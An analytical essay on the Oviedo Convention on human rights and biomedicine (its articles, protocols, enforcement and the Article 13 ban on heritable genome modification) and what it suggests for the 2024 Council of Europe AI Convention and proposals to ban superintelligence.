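# The Oviedo Convention on biomedicine as a model for binding AI treaties

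## What the Oviedo Convention is and how it binds states

The Oviedo Convention is a European treaty on human rights in medicine and biology, named after the Spanish city where it opened for signature in 1997. States that join it must protect certain rights in their own law, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment. They must also forbid some practices, such as the sale of organs and changes to the human genome that later generations would inherit. Some advocates of binding international rules on artificial intelligence cite the treaty as a model for an agreement on general principles, and others as evidence that states can forbid a technology outright. The strength of either argument depends on what the treaty requires of its members and what happens when one of them fails to comply.

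The treaty belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is separate from the European Union, but the EU can sign the Council's treaties. The Council of Europe (2026) reported that the EU and eight countries had signed a new one on confiscating criminal assets. National governments sit in the Council's Committee of Ministers, which adopts treaties, and members of national parliaments sit in its Parliamentary Assembly, which gives opinions on them. The Council's European Court of Human Rights hears complaints under an older and much better known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950.

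### From proposal to treaty in force

In June 1990, Europe's justice ministers recommended that the Council of Europe look into a framework convention on bioethics, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves detail to later instruments or national law. A year later, the Parliamentary Assembly called for "a main text with general principles and additional protocols on specific aspects". According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), the Committee of Ministers commissioned a draft in September 1991, a first version went to public consultation in July 1994, and the ministers adopted the final text on 19 November 1996. The legal scholar Roberto Andorno describes the convention in *The Oviedo Convention* as the first comprehensive multilateral treaty on human rights in biomedicine.

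A state joins in two steps. It first signs, which shows support but does not yet commit it to the treaty's obligations. It becomes a Party only when it ratifies, by depositing a formal document with the Council's Secretary General. A state can wait indefinitely between the two steps. Italy signed on the first day, 4 April 1997, but had not ratified by November 2025, when the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) listed 31 ratifications.

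Article 33 required five ratifications for the Convention to enter into force, at least four of them by Council of Europe members. All five came from members: Slovakia, San Marino, Greece and Slovenia in 1998, then Denmark on 10 August 1999. The Convention took effect on 1 December 1999, the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ended. Five non-members that took part in the drafting (Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Japan and the United States) may sign on the same terms as members. Any other non-member state needs an invitation, which under Article 34 requires the agreement of every Party represented on the Committee of Ministers.

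### General principles, unevenly detailed

Article 2 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997) provides that a person's interests and welfare "shall prevail over the sole interest of society or science". The drafters intended this as a guide to reading every other article. The word "sole" means that the interests of society and science still count, but rank just below those of the individual.

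The rule on consent follows from that priority. Under Article 5, doctors may intervene only after the patient has freely agreed, knowing the purpose, nature, consequences and risks, and the patient may withdraw at any time. Articles 6 to 9 cover people who cannot decide for themselves, including children and patients in an emergency. Article 10 protects the privacy of health information and gives people the right to know, or not to know, what others have collected about their health. Scientists are in principle free to do research (Article 15), but research on a person must meet all the conditions in Article 16. These include that no comparably effective alternative exists, that the risks are proportionate to the potential benefits, that the project has been approved after independent review, and that the person has given explicit, documented consent.

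Article 28, by contrast, obliges governments to ensure that the fundamental questions raised by biology and medicine receive "appropriate public discussion". The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that the word "appropriate" lets each state choose its own procedure, and gives ethics committees as one example. A government could comply by doing very little, and would clearly breach the duty only if it did almost nothing.

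Some articles are much more detailed than others. Under Article 20, a child may donate bone marrow only to a brother or sister, and only if the donation could save a life and no compatible donor able to consent is available. Article 7 allows doctors to treat a serious mental disorder without consent if the patient's health would otherwise probably suffer serious harm, "subject to protective conditions prescribed by law". These conditions must include supervision, control and a right of appeal, but each state decides their content. The treaty also guarantees rights to "everyone" but leaves the definition of the word to domestic law, because the drafters could not agree on one.

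The Convention relies heavily on national law. Article 1 obliges each Party to give effect to the treaty in its internal law. In many countries judges can apply the articles on individual rights directly, while the vaguer principles may need new legislation. The treaty sets a minimum level of protection, which Article 27 allows states to exceed.

### Protocols, and the one that stalled

The other means of adding detail is the additional protocol, a separate treaty under Article 31 that binds only the states that ratify it. A state must join the main treaty to join a protocol, but not the other way round, and no protocol may offer people less protection than the main text. Besides the 1998 protocol against human cloning, the Council of Europe's chart lists three in force:

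| Protocol | Opened for signature | In force | Ratifications by 14 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation of organs and tissues | 24 January 2002 | 1 May 2006 | 15 |
| Biomedical research | 25 January 2005 | 1 September 2007 | 13 |
| Genetic testing for health purposes | 27 November 2008 | 1 July 2018 | 6 |

The transplantation protocol is an example of this extra detail. The main treaty allows a living person to donate an organ only when no suitable organ from a dead donor and no comparable treatment is available. The protocol adds that the donor should have a close personal relationship with the recipient or, failing that, approval from an independent body. Switzerland ratified the protocol but declined to accept this rule, because Swiss law contained no such requirement. More than half of the Parties to the main treaty have not ratified the protocol. The genetic testing protocol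 took almost ten years to get its first five ratifications. Newer protocols have had less time to gather support, but many governments seem content with the principles alone.

A further protocol, on involuntary psychiatric placement and treatment, has been in preparation since 2011. It would spell out the protective conditions that Article 7 left open. According to the Council's own history in *Draft Additional Protocol to the Convention on human rights and biomedicine*, a binding text is needed because some member states lack adequate safeguards for people confined or treated against their will. Opponents reply that the text would entrench coercion when states should be ending it. They rely on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which every Council member has ratified. As Heuwing (2026) explains in *A Vote Against Making Things Worse*, the UN committee overseeing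 that convention reads it as prohibiting involuntary admission and treatment, whatever the safeguards.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe opposed the draft protocol in 2016. The Committee of Ministers replied that year that the protocol would help to prevent abuses, and drafting continued. In May 2022 the ministers ordered additional texts on voluntary care, which froze adoption until the end of 2024, according to Inclusion Europe's *Joint statement welcoming the suspension of the adoption*. On 28 January 2026 the Assembly adopted a formal negative opinion, *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2026), with 63 votes in favour, none against and three abstentions, according to its record of the vote.

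That vote is not final, because Article 32 leaves approval of protocols to the Committee of Ministers. On 17 June 2026 the ministers adopted a separate text on respect for autonomy in mental healthcare, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)8 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026), but recommendations do not bind states. The draft protocol remained pending. In July, thirteen organisations called for its withdrawal in the European Disability Forum's *Council of Europe must not legitimise coercion in psychiatry*, and on 29 September Heuwing still described it as a draft.

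### Enforcement

The Convention is enforced mostly in national courts. Article 23 requires each Party to provide a judicial procedure that can stop an unlawful infringement at short notice. The procedure must also cover threatened infringements, because damage to a person's body may be irreversible. Under Article 24, anyone who has suffered "undue damage" from an intervention is entitled to fair compensation on terms set by national law. The damage must be "undue" because some damage, such as an amputation, is part of the treatment. Article 25 obliges Parties to provide "appropriate sanctions" for infringements. The treaty sets no minimum penalty, though the drafters expected national law to take account of the seriousness of the offence.

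The treaty provides for little international supervision. Under Article 30, the Secretary General may ask any Party to explain how its law implements the treaty, and the Party must answer. The treaty sets no reporting schedule and specifies no next step if the answer is unsatisfactory.

The drafters considered stronger oversight. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Request for an advisory opinion under Article 29 of the Convention* (2021), the Parliamentary Assembly proposed in 1995 to create a monitoring body linked to the Court. A draft article would also have let national courts refer questions of interpretation to the Court in the middle of a case. The Court welcomed a role in interpreting the treaty but objected to referrals, since an answer given at that stage might hamper it if the same dispute later came before it as a complaint under the European Convention on Human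 Rights. The drafters settled on Article 29, which allows the Court to give advisory opinions on legal questions, without reference to any pending case, at the request of a Party's government or of the Council's bioethics committee. A request from the committee needs a two-thirds majority, with only the Parties' representatives voting.

Nobody used the procedure for twenty years. In December 2019 the committee, which was working on the psychiatric protocol, asked the Court which protective conditions a state must regulate under Article 7. It also asked whether the same conditions apply when the purpose of the treatment is to protect other people. Five governments argued that the Court had no jurisdiction over the Oviedo Convention, and twelve argued that it did. In September 2021 the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction but declined to answer either question.

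The Court gave two main reasons. First, Article 7 deliberately leaves the conditions to the Parties, so specifying them would be legislating, which the treaty assigns to protocols. Second, an advisory opinion must not prejudge issues that might come before the Court in a real case under the European Convention on Human Rights, where it already had extensive case law on psychiatric treatment. Four of the seventeen judges dissented, finding the questions admissible. The outcome was circular because the committee had sought clarity for its work on Article 7 and the Court sent it back to the protocol process, which has yet to produce a protocol.

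Asta (2022), in *The ECtHR's Decision to Dismiss the First Request*, expects the decision to put the Court's advisory role "back in the attic". That seems likely for the many subjects that both the Oviedo Convention and the European Convention on Human Rights cover. The Court might be more willing to answer a question about an Oviedo article with no close counterpart in the older treaty, but nobody has yet submitted one.

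An individual cannot take a state to the European Court of Human Rights for breaching the Oviedo Convention. However, the Council of Europe's explanatory report says that the same facts may support a complaint under the European Convention on Human Rights if they also violate a right in that treaty. This route is open in every state that is Party to the Oviedo Convention, since the Court noted in 2021 that all of them are also bound by the European Convention. The Oviedo Convention does not provide for inspections, fines or other penalties against states. The sanctions in Article 25 apply under national law to whoever breaks the rules, and a government that fails to enact them faces little more than a letter from the Secretary General.

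### Exceptions, reservations and changes

Article 26 allows a state to restrict the treaty's protections only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for public safety, the prevention of crime, public health or the rights of others. The standard example is compulsory isolation of a patient with a dangerous infection. The drafters borrowed this formula from the European Convention on Human Rights but removed national security, morals, public order and the economic well-being of the country from the permitted grounds. They also ruled out war as a ground for exceptions.

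States may not restrict eight of the articles, even on the permitted grounds. These cover genetic discrimination (11), interventions on the genome (13), choosing a child's sex (14), research on people (16 and 17), living organ donors (19 and 20) and financial gain from the body (21). Consent, the treaty's central medical principle, is not among them, so states can restrict it on those grounds, unlike the rule on sex selection.

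Although the eight articles allow no restrictions, a state can still opt out of them when it joins. Article 36 lets it make a reservation, a declaration that a given provision will not fully bind it. All six states with reservations on the Council of Europe's chart have reserved against at least one of the eight. Denmark, Croatia and Norway wanted to let a child donate bone marrow to a parent, which Article 20 does not permit. Armenia declined to apply Article 14 because its law allows parents of three children of the same sex to choose the sex of the next. No state has reserved against Article 13.

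A state may enter a reservation only when it signs or ratifies, only against a particular provision, and only to the extent that a law already in force conflicts with that provision. It must also briefly describe the law. A Party therefore cannot add a reservation later to make room for a new statute. However, Article 37 lets it leave the treaty at any time, with roughly three months' notice and without giving reasons.

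The remaining option is to amend the text. Under Article 32, a Party, the bioethics committee or the Committee of Ministers may propose an amendment. The bioethics committee must adopt it by two-thirds of the votes cast, and every Council member has a vote, even those that never joined the treaty. The Committee of Ministers must then approve it. The amendment takes effect only once five Parties, including four Council members, have accepted it. It binds only the Parties that accept it, so different Parties could end up with different obligations.

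Article 32 also required the committee to re-examine the whole treaty within five years of its entry into force, that is by December 2004, and afterwards at intervals the committee chooses, "to monitor scientific developments". The committee does not have to propose changes, and the 1997 wording continues to apply if it proposes none or if too few states accept them.

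## The case for an AI convention of principles, and the treaty adopted in 2024

An early proposal to do for AI what the Oviedo Convention had done for biomedicine came from a study that the Council of Europe had commissioned. In 2015 its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) appointed a French member, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, to report on AI and human rights. It also asked the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies the social effects of technology, for expert background. The institute's study, *Human rights in the robot age* (van Est and Gerritsen, 2017), began with a parallel to the 1990s. Advances in genetics had prompted the Assembly to call for a bioethics treaty, and by 1997 Europe had one. The study argued that digital technology now needed a similar treaty.

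Bioethics law had concentrated on techniques that work inside the body, but phones, robots and software can also affect people intimately from outside it. Websites and apps run psychological experiments on millions of people by showing different users different versions of a page to learn what changes their behaviour. The Oviedo Convention requires independent review and explicit consent for research on a person. Van Est and Gerritsen wanted the Council of Europe to say whether companies that experiment on their users should follow the ethics codes for psychological research.

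Their central argument is that a treaty can set the default in favour of the individual when rights compete with other interests. Governments tend to debate each new form of surveillance separately, and security or economic interests mostly win, so privacy steadily erodes even though no single decision abolishes it. When Dutch consumers worried about shops tracking them through their phones' Wi-Fi, for instance, members of the government replied that people could switch their phones off. In their view, Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention sets such a default by ranking a person's interests above the sole interest of society or science, so whoever wants to override them has to justify it each time.

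This is a good reason to put such a rule in a treaty, but it makes Article 2 sound stronger than it is, because Article 26 lets states restrict even the right to consent. A default of this kind requires those who depart from it to justify doing so, but it doesn't settle whether they may.

The main recommendation was that the Assembly call for a convention on "safeguarding human rights in the robot age", with common principles for robotics, AI, virtual reality and connected devices. The proposed initial agenda had eleven items, including two new rights: a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and a right to meaningful human contact. The right to human contact would matter, for example, to an elderly person whose carers want to hand their work to a robot.

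### What the Assembly asked for

The Assembly did not follow the main recommendation. Le Déaut's own report, PACE's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), proposed guidelines instead, and the Assembly unanimously adopted an amended version as Recommendation 2102 on 28 April 2017. In it, the Assembly asked the Committee of Ministers to finish updating the Council's data protection treaty and to define a framework for care robots. The guidelines were to cover transparency, human control over every machine, and the ability to refuse profiling or to choose a human carer.

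Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention appears in the adopted text but not in Le Déaut's draft, so members added it before adoption. They also added a paragraph stating that a human being is always responsible, even when an AI system seems to decide independently. The Assembly adopted a principle from the Oviedo Convention but did not ask for a similar treaty.

Three years later, in October 2020, the Assembly went further and called in Recommendation 2181 for a legally binding instrument on AI, "possibly in the form of a convention". According to PACE's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Assembly had concluded that companies' voluntary principles were inadequate because they do not necessarily lead to democratic oversight. It wanted the instrument to cover the whole life of an AI system, bind private as well as public actors, and include mechanisms to ensure that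 states complied.

### Drawing AI principles from existing treaties

Mantelero (2020), in *Regulating AI within the Human Rights Framework*, set out a four-step method for turning a medical treaty's principles into rules for software. The first step is to map the binding treaties in a field and the non-binding guidance that applies them. The second is to identify their key principles. The third, which he calls contextualisation, is to adapt each principle to the conditions that AI creates. The fourth is to compare the results across fields and look for a common core. He starts from treaties on particular subjects rather than from rights in the abstract because new AI rules would then fit more easily with law that states have already accepted.

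Mantelero tried the method on data protection and healthcare. He took nine areas from biomedicine: the primacy of the human being, equitable access to healthcare, acceptability (respect for medical ethics and local culture), beneficence, private life and the right to information, professional standards, non-discrimination, the role of experts, and public debate.

The reworked principle of primacy is that better performance cannot override people's interests and welfare, because with AI the interest that competes with the individual's is more often efficiency than science. The principle applies to development as well as use, so a company could breach it by violating people's rights while building a system, even if the finished product harmed nobody.

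The right to information needs less change. An AI health application should respect a patient's wish to know or not to know, as Article 10 already requires of doctors, unless the patient's ignorance would seriously endanger other people's health. A program that finds signs of an inherited disease in a scan taken for another reason would have to check whether the patient wants to be told.

The method yields less from biomedicine than from data protection, because nearly all AI uses data, whereas healthcare is one of many sectors that use AI. Opaque systems also weaken consent, the main safeguard in both fields, since people cannot meaningfully agree to something that neither they nor their doctor can understand. Newer forms of consent, such as asking patients again as a project changes, solve only part of this problem. Where consent is inadequate, Mantelero falls back on beneficence, the principle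 that the patient's best interest should decide. The drawback is that someone other than the patient then judges what that interest is, which the Oviedo Convention's consent rule exists largely to prevent.

### From expert committee to treaty

In 2019, before the Assembly's 2020 call, the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. CAHAI's study of December 2020 included the option of a framework convention. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) reports that the study gave three reasons for this form: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to accept broad duties, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

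A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text from 2022. In *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention*, the committee's later chair, Hernández Ramos (2025), counts 46 member states, eleven other states, the EU and 64 representatives of civil society, industry and academia among the participants. But only potential Parties could attend the drafting group. The Assembly's rapporteur, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, complained that some of the last compromises reached the full committee too late for meaningful debate. The committee agreed on the text on the evening of 14 March 2024, the last day of its final session. The ministers adopted the AI Convention on 17 May and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

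| | Oviedo Convention | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Priority of the individual, consent, privacy, fair access to care; detailed rules on some practices | Dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, safe innovation |
| Public and private actors | Same rules for both, through national law | Treaty duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them; each state chooses how to address risks from other companies |
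| National security and defence | Not permitted grounds for restricting rights | States need not apply the treaty to national security activities; defence is outside it |
| Research | Sets conditions for research on people | Does not cover systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Bans | Several, including heritable genome modification | None; states must assess whether any are needed |
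| Oversight | Secretary General may request explanations; Court may give advisory opinions | Conference of the Parties; reports within two years and periodically afterwards; independent national oversight |
| Reservations | Allowed where existing law conflicts with a particular provision | Allowed only under a clause for federal states |
| Protocols | Article 31 provides for them; four in force | No article on protocols, though the Parties may consider supplementing the treaty |
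| States outside Europe | No Parties | Signatories include Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay |

The AI Convention requires states to report on a schedule, which the Oviedo Convention never did, and it is stricter on reservations, allowing almost none. But states have little use for reservations when the treaty lets them choose how to carry out most of their duties.

Much of the Oviedo Convention governs what researchers may do before a treatment reaches ordinary patients, whereas the AI Convention mostly begins to apply when a system becomes available for use. A state could therefore leave dangerous development work largely unregulated without breaching the AI Convention.

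### Principles without the default

In 2022, while the experts were still at work, Mantelero complained that both the Council of Europe and the EU had abandoned the idea of common principles for AI in favour of narrower matters such as risk management and bans on particular applications. The Council of Europe's final text, however, dropped the bans and devoted Chapter III to principles, several of which match his list. Another article provides for public consultation, much as Article 28 of the Oviedo Convention provides for public discussion.

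The AI Convention, however, omits the principle at the centre of the Rathenau argument, that the individual ranks above the interests of society or science. Article 4 requires states to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations, and the official commentary confirms that the treaty creates no new ones. Stoyanova finds that this adds little, because it leaves open what those obligations require when a public authority or a company uses AI.

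Earlier drafts were more specific, giving people a right to human review of certain decisions and a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. A July 2023 draft still included the right to know and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead, which came close to the Rathenau proposal on human contact. The final Article 15 requires states only to "seek to ensure" that people are told they are interacting with AI, "as appropriate for the context".

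General wording is not always weaker in practice. Stoyanova compares the AI Convention with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies directly and places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. A tool for examining asylum claims can fall outside that category if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The AI Convention has no such category, so its general duties apply to every system within its scope. Stoyanova also expects its principles to help the European Court of Human Rights interpret older rights in cases about AI. That may be their main legal effect, and it would not depend on every state writing good legislation.

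### How the bans disappeared

Under Article 16, each Party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that carries out the assessment and decides against a ban has complied. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, by contrast, prohibits heritable genome modification.

The first draft, of June 2022, was much firmer. Stoyanova identifies two routes to prohibition in it, one leading to a full or partial ban once a state had found an unacceptable risk that no other measure could reduce, and the other banning certain systems directly. The draft also provided for national supervisory authorities whose procedures could end in a ban. The revised draft of January 2023 contained none of these provisions. Later versions replaced "authorities" with "mechanisms" and dropped the word "supervision".

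Nobody outside the negotiations can document why, because the states' positions remain confidential. When the committee published the revised draft, it described the text as the work of the chair and the secretariat. The first draft may have had no more backing than that, so governments may never have agreed to the bans in the first place.

In April 2024, when the Assembly had one more chance to strengthen the clause, its legal affairs committee proposed requiring states to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban" on incompatible uses. Each state would still have decided which uses were incompatible, but it would have needed the legal means to stop them. The ministers instead kept the duty to assess whether a moratorium or ban was needed.

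### The exemptions and what they bought

In its report, PACE's formal response to the draft, the same committee called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". States must address the risks that private actors create, but they may either apply the treaty's principles to those actors or take "other appropriate measures". According to the official commentary, these measures may be voluntary. The committee urged every Council member to apply the principles to private actors, and Norway has declared that it will.

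The committee wanted states to be able to restrict the treaty only where an activity was necessary to protect national security or defence. The final text exempts any activity related to national security, on the understanding that it complies with international law. The committee also proposed deleting the separate exclusion for defence, but the ministers kept it.

Hernández Ramos replies that the alternative was no treaty. The committee worked by consensus, and the dispute over companies nearly ended the talks. European lawyers are used to the idea that human rights can impose duties in relations between private parties, but the legal systems of several of the other states did not recognize it. He adds that other laws, such as the AI Act, can regulate companies better. That answer is fair for the EU but weaker for countries without a comparable law, whose people a treaty of this kind could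 help most.

As a later chair of the committee, he has an interest in defending its work, and the record is confidential, so it is impossible to check how far each government would have gone. But the range of signatories does support him. By late 2025, sixteen states and the EU had signed the 2024 treaty, and five of those states were from outside Europe. The Oviedo Convention still had no Party from outside Europe after 28 years.

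The AI Convention still needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Hernández Ramos reported none in late 2025. He expected the first to prompt many more, because only states that have ratified may help write the rules for the Conference of the Parties. By October 2026, eighteen states and the EU had signed, but no ratification had been reported. The Oviedo Convention had four ratifications at the same age, some 25 months after it opened for signature, even though it imposes firmer duties. The AI Convention's looser terms seem to have attracted more signatories without making governments quicker to ratify.

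In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas propose combining the two designs. Their framework convention for AI would have a wide scope, but would also set specific obligations, and the means to implement them, on issues where states already agree. The Oviedo Convention is closer to this hybrid than the AI Convention is, since it has both a vague duty to hold public discussion and exact rules on when a child may donate bone marrow. The hybrid depends on finding uses of AI that enough governments are ready to restrict in the same terms, and the CAI's negotiators wrote no such restriction into the treaty.

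## The case for banning a technology outright, as Article 13 does

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention is the kind of specific obligation that the AI Convention's negotiators left out. It permits interventions to modify the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if their aim is not "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". An intervention that fails either condition is unlawful whatever its potential benefits, and states may not make exceptions.

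Advocates of banning the most dangerous kinds of AI often cite human cloning and altering human DNA as things the world has already renounced. Article 13 forbids something narrower than a technology, so how far it supports their case depends on exactly what it forbids.

### What the article allows and forbids

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* separates changes to body cells, which affect only the patient, from changes to the cells that carry genetic information to later generations. The two conditions sort the main cases as follows:

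| Intervention | Permitted purpose? | Aims to change descendants' genomes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casgevy, a gene-editing therapy for sickle cell disease that alters body cells | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Chemotherapy that happens to damage a patient's sperm | Yes | No, this is a side effect | Allowed |
| Editing a healthy athlete's muscle cells to add strength | No | No | Forbidden |
| Editing an embryo to prevent a disease, then bringing it to birth | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
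| Editing embryos in a laboratory to study a disease | Yes | No, if nobody uses them for procreation | Allowed with ethical or regulatory approval |

The best-known case of embryo editing shows how Article 13's conditions work together. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV. The Spanish magazine Telos calls this an enhancement rather than prevention or therapy. That is debatable, since the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) define a preventive purpose as avoiding the occurrence of a disease. A court in a country bound by the treaty (China is not) could leave the question open, because the twins could pass the change on to their own children.

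Article 13 leaves laboratory research more freedom than its wording suggests, but Article 18 limits that freedom. It lets each state decide whether to allow research on embryos, and forbids creating embryos for research. Scientists who want to edit embryos must therefore use ones that were created for another purpose, such as fertility treatment.

Article 13 allows genome editing, and doctors use it. The article prohibits using it for enhancement or to create people whose inherited genes have been altered.

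### The dispute over "aim" and "descendants"

Some women carry a disease in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and contain a little DNA of their own. Doctors can replace the faulty mitochondria with a donor's healthy ones, so that the child does not inherit the disease and a daughter will not pass it on. *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* asks whether Article 13 forbids this. The doctors aim for a healthy child, and the benefit to later generations might be a secondary aim or only an effect they foresee.

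A doctor could say much the same about almost any edited embryo, so excusing foreseen effects would leave little of the ban. That reading would also contradict the Explanatory Report, which rules out genetic modification of sperm or eggs for fertilisation. But the word "aim" does make the argument possible.

The Council of Europe's bioethics committee began re-examining Article 13 in November 2020 and could have settled the matter. In 2022 it decided that the conditions for changing the text "were not met" and instead issued clarifications, which *Genome Editing in Human Gametes and Embryos* describes as in effect an official interpretation. The clarifications define the three permitted purposes and confirm that the article covers research as well as treatment, but they do not define "aim" or "descendants". They bar the use for procreation of embryos that have undergone an intervention "seeking"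 to modify descendants' genomes, but "seeking" only restates the disputed term "aim".

The clarifications do support part of an earlier challenge. *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention* (Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez, 2019) argues, more narrowly than its title suggests, that Article 13 does not restrict basic research and forbids only the clinical use of editing on embryos that doctors will transfer to a womb.

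Bernardo Álvarez (2026), in *Human germline genome editing*, goes further and questions whether every edit to such an embryo modifies "the genome of any descendants". Her example is a parent with one faulty and one healthy copy of the gene behind Huntington's disease, whose children each have an even chance of inheriting either copy. If doctors edit an affected embryo to carry the healthy version, chance could have produced the same result, and the edit adds no gene variant new to the family. In her view, such an edit manipulates natural randomness rather than modifying the descendants' genome. She makes a similar argument about cystic fibrosis, which a child develops only after inheriting a faulty copy from each parent.

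The argument is ingenious, but it applies best to couples who have the least need for editing. If a couple can have a healthy embryo by chance, doctors can usually test several embryos and transfer a healthy one, and the Explanatory Report says that the treaty's rules on genetic tests do not prevent this. Editing would matter most to couples who cannot have a healthy embryo by chance, for example because both have cystic fibrosis. Their child would need a variant that neither parent carries, so the reinterpretation would not obviously help them. The reinterpretation must also be reconciled with the Explanatory Report's statement that "any modification" is not allowed.

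A better-drafted rule could avoid most of this. In September 2023 a committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously adopted a draft recommendation by its rapporteur, Schennach (2023), calling for a total ban on establishing a pregnancy with embryos or germ cells whose nuclear DNA someone has intentionally edited. Whether a doctor has established such a pregnancy is a question of fact that doesn't depend on what the doctor hoped to achieve for later generations. Because the ban covers only nuclear DNA, it also leaves out mitochondrial replacement, the case that made "aim" so hard to interpret.

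### Adding a ban by protocol

The main treaty did not expressly ban human cloning. Its text was already final when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Cloning copies a genome without necessarily modifying it, so Article 13 did not clearly cover it. The Council of Europe responded with an additional protocol banning it, which opened for signature in January 1998, nine months after the Convention, and entered into force in 2001.

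The convention's protocol on cloning prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. "Genetically identical" means having the same nuclear genes. Like Article 13, the protocol permits no exceptions and depends on what the scientist seeks to do. Relying on intent causes less trouble here because nobody clones a person as a side effect of something else. The protocol leaves the meaning of "human being" to national law, so governments that disagreed about the status of embryos could still agree to ban cloned babies.

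The protocol is the best evidence in the Oviedo system that states can agree on principles first and add a prohibition once a particular danger becomes clear. Supporters of an AI ban could not copy the procedure exactly, because the AI Convention has no article on protocols. They would also need to identify an act that governments can define as precisely as creating a genetically identical child.

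### Two reasons for a ban

Article 13 does not give a reason for its ban. Coghlan, in *Heritable human genome editing*, sorts the usual justifications into "pragmatic" and "principled" ones. The pragmatic case is that heritable modification is not yet safe. Even its proponents agree, but better evidence could remove this objection. The principled case, which would still apply if the technique were safe, is that people should not design their descendants, or that altering the genome threatens the unity of the human species, on which equal rights depend. A 1982 Council of Europe recommendation, quoted in *Is selecting better than modifying?*, derived a right to inherit "a genetic pattern which has not been artificially changed" from human dignity.

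In *Germline Engineering and Human Rights*, Charo accepts the need to manage risk but rejects the principled case for a ban. She argues that there is no fixed human genome to protect, because the genome changes constantly and already includes Neanderthal DNA, and that dignity cannot depend on having a particular genome. She adds that critics in the 1980s expected in vitro fertilisation to damage relations between parents and children, and it did not.

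Coghlan thinks such critics have the stronger argument about individual rights, which usually take priority unless someone justifies a restriction. But he objects that they assume one contested theory of the basis of human rights. He suggests treating the bans as "self-defence" provisions, through which human rights law protects the conditions it needs to survive.

Governments could adopt Article 13 without settling this dispute because both reasons currently support the same rule. If heritable modification became safe, only the ethical objection would still support the ban. The committee that re-examined the article in 2022 cited both scientific and ethical considerations and did not say which conditions would justify a change.

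### How advocates of AI bans use the precedent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, defended the idea in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. Asked whether regulation was still possible, he said, "We've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before," and gave the example of cloning people and improving their DNA. Anyone who could do this would make a lot of money, he said, but when scientists and the public discussed it in the 1970s, they found it disgusting and feared losing control over the species, and it was stigmatised and then banned.

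Tegmark compresses the history. The most famous debate of the 1970s, at the Asilomar conferences in California, was about moving DNA between organisms. According to Telos, it concentrated on laboratory safety and on how scientists could lift a moratorium they had imposed on themselves, and largely ignored wider ethical questions. Europe's binding rules on cloning and heritable modification came some twenty years later. This order of events still supports Tegmark's point about stigma, but it also suggests that it may be easier for a treaty to formalize an existing taboo than to create a new one.

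The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that they will never permit. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop the CRISPR method of editing genes. As evidence that such agreements are possible, the call cites earlier ones, including treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005, which it says "established a crucial global norm".

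The UN declaration has the advantage of coming from a worldwide body, but it is not binding. The Council of Europe's protocol is binding, so one might expect a campaign for a binding agreement to prefer it. Tegmark's interview and the call's list of precedents both cite the norm against cloning or altering people, but neither mentions the Oviedo Convention.

### An AI rule in the form of Article 13

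The closest AI equivalent of Article 13 might read: "Developers may seek to make an AI system more capable only for scientific, medical or commercial purposes, and only if their aim is not to create superintelligence."

Including "commercial" in the list of purposes would allow almost every project, and leaving it out would outlaw most of the industry. The second half of the rule is even weaker, because a company that set out to build the best possible programmer and ended up with a superintelligence would have complied. Article 13 can tolerate unintended effects because chemotherapy that damages sperm does not produce the designed people its drafters feared, but an unintended superintelligence would be as dangerous as an intended one.

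Schennach's solution, to forbid an observable step instead of an aim, is also harder to apply to AI. An edited embryo cannot become a child until someone transfers it to a womb. AI development has visible steps too, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, but none reliably marks the point at which a system becomes superintelligent. If the danger is loss of control, it could begin before release.

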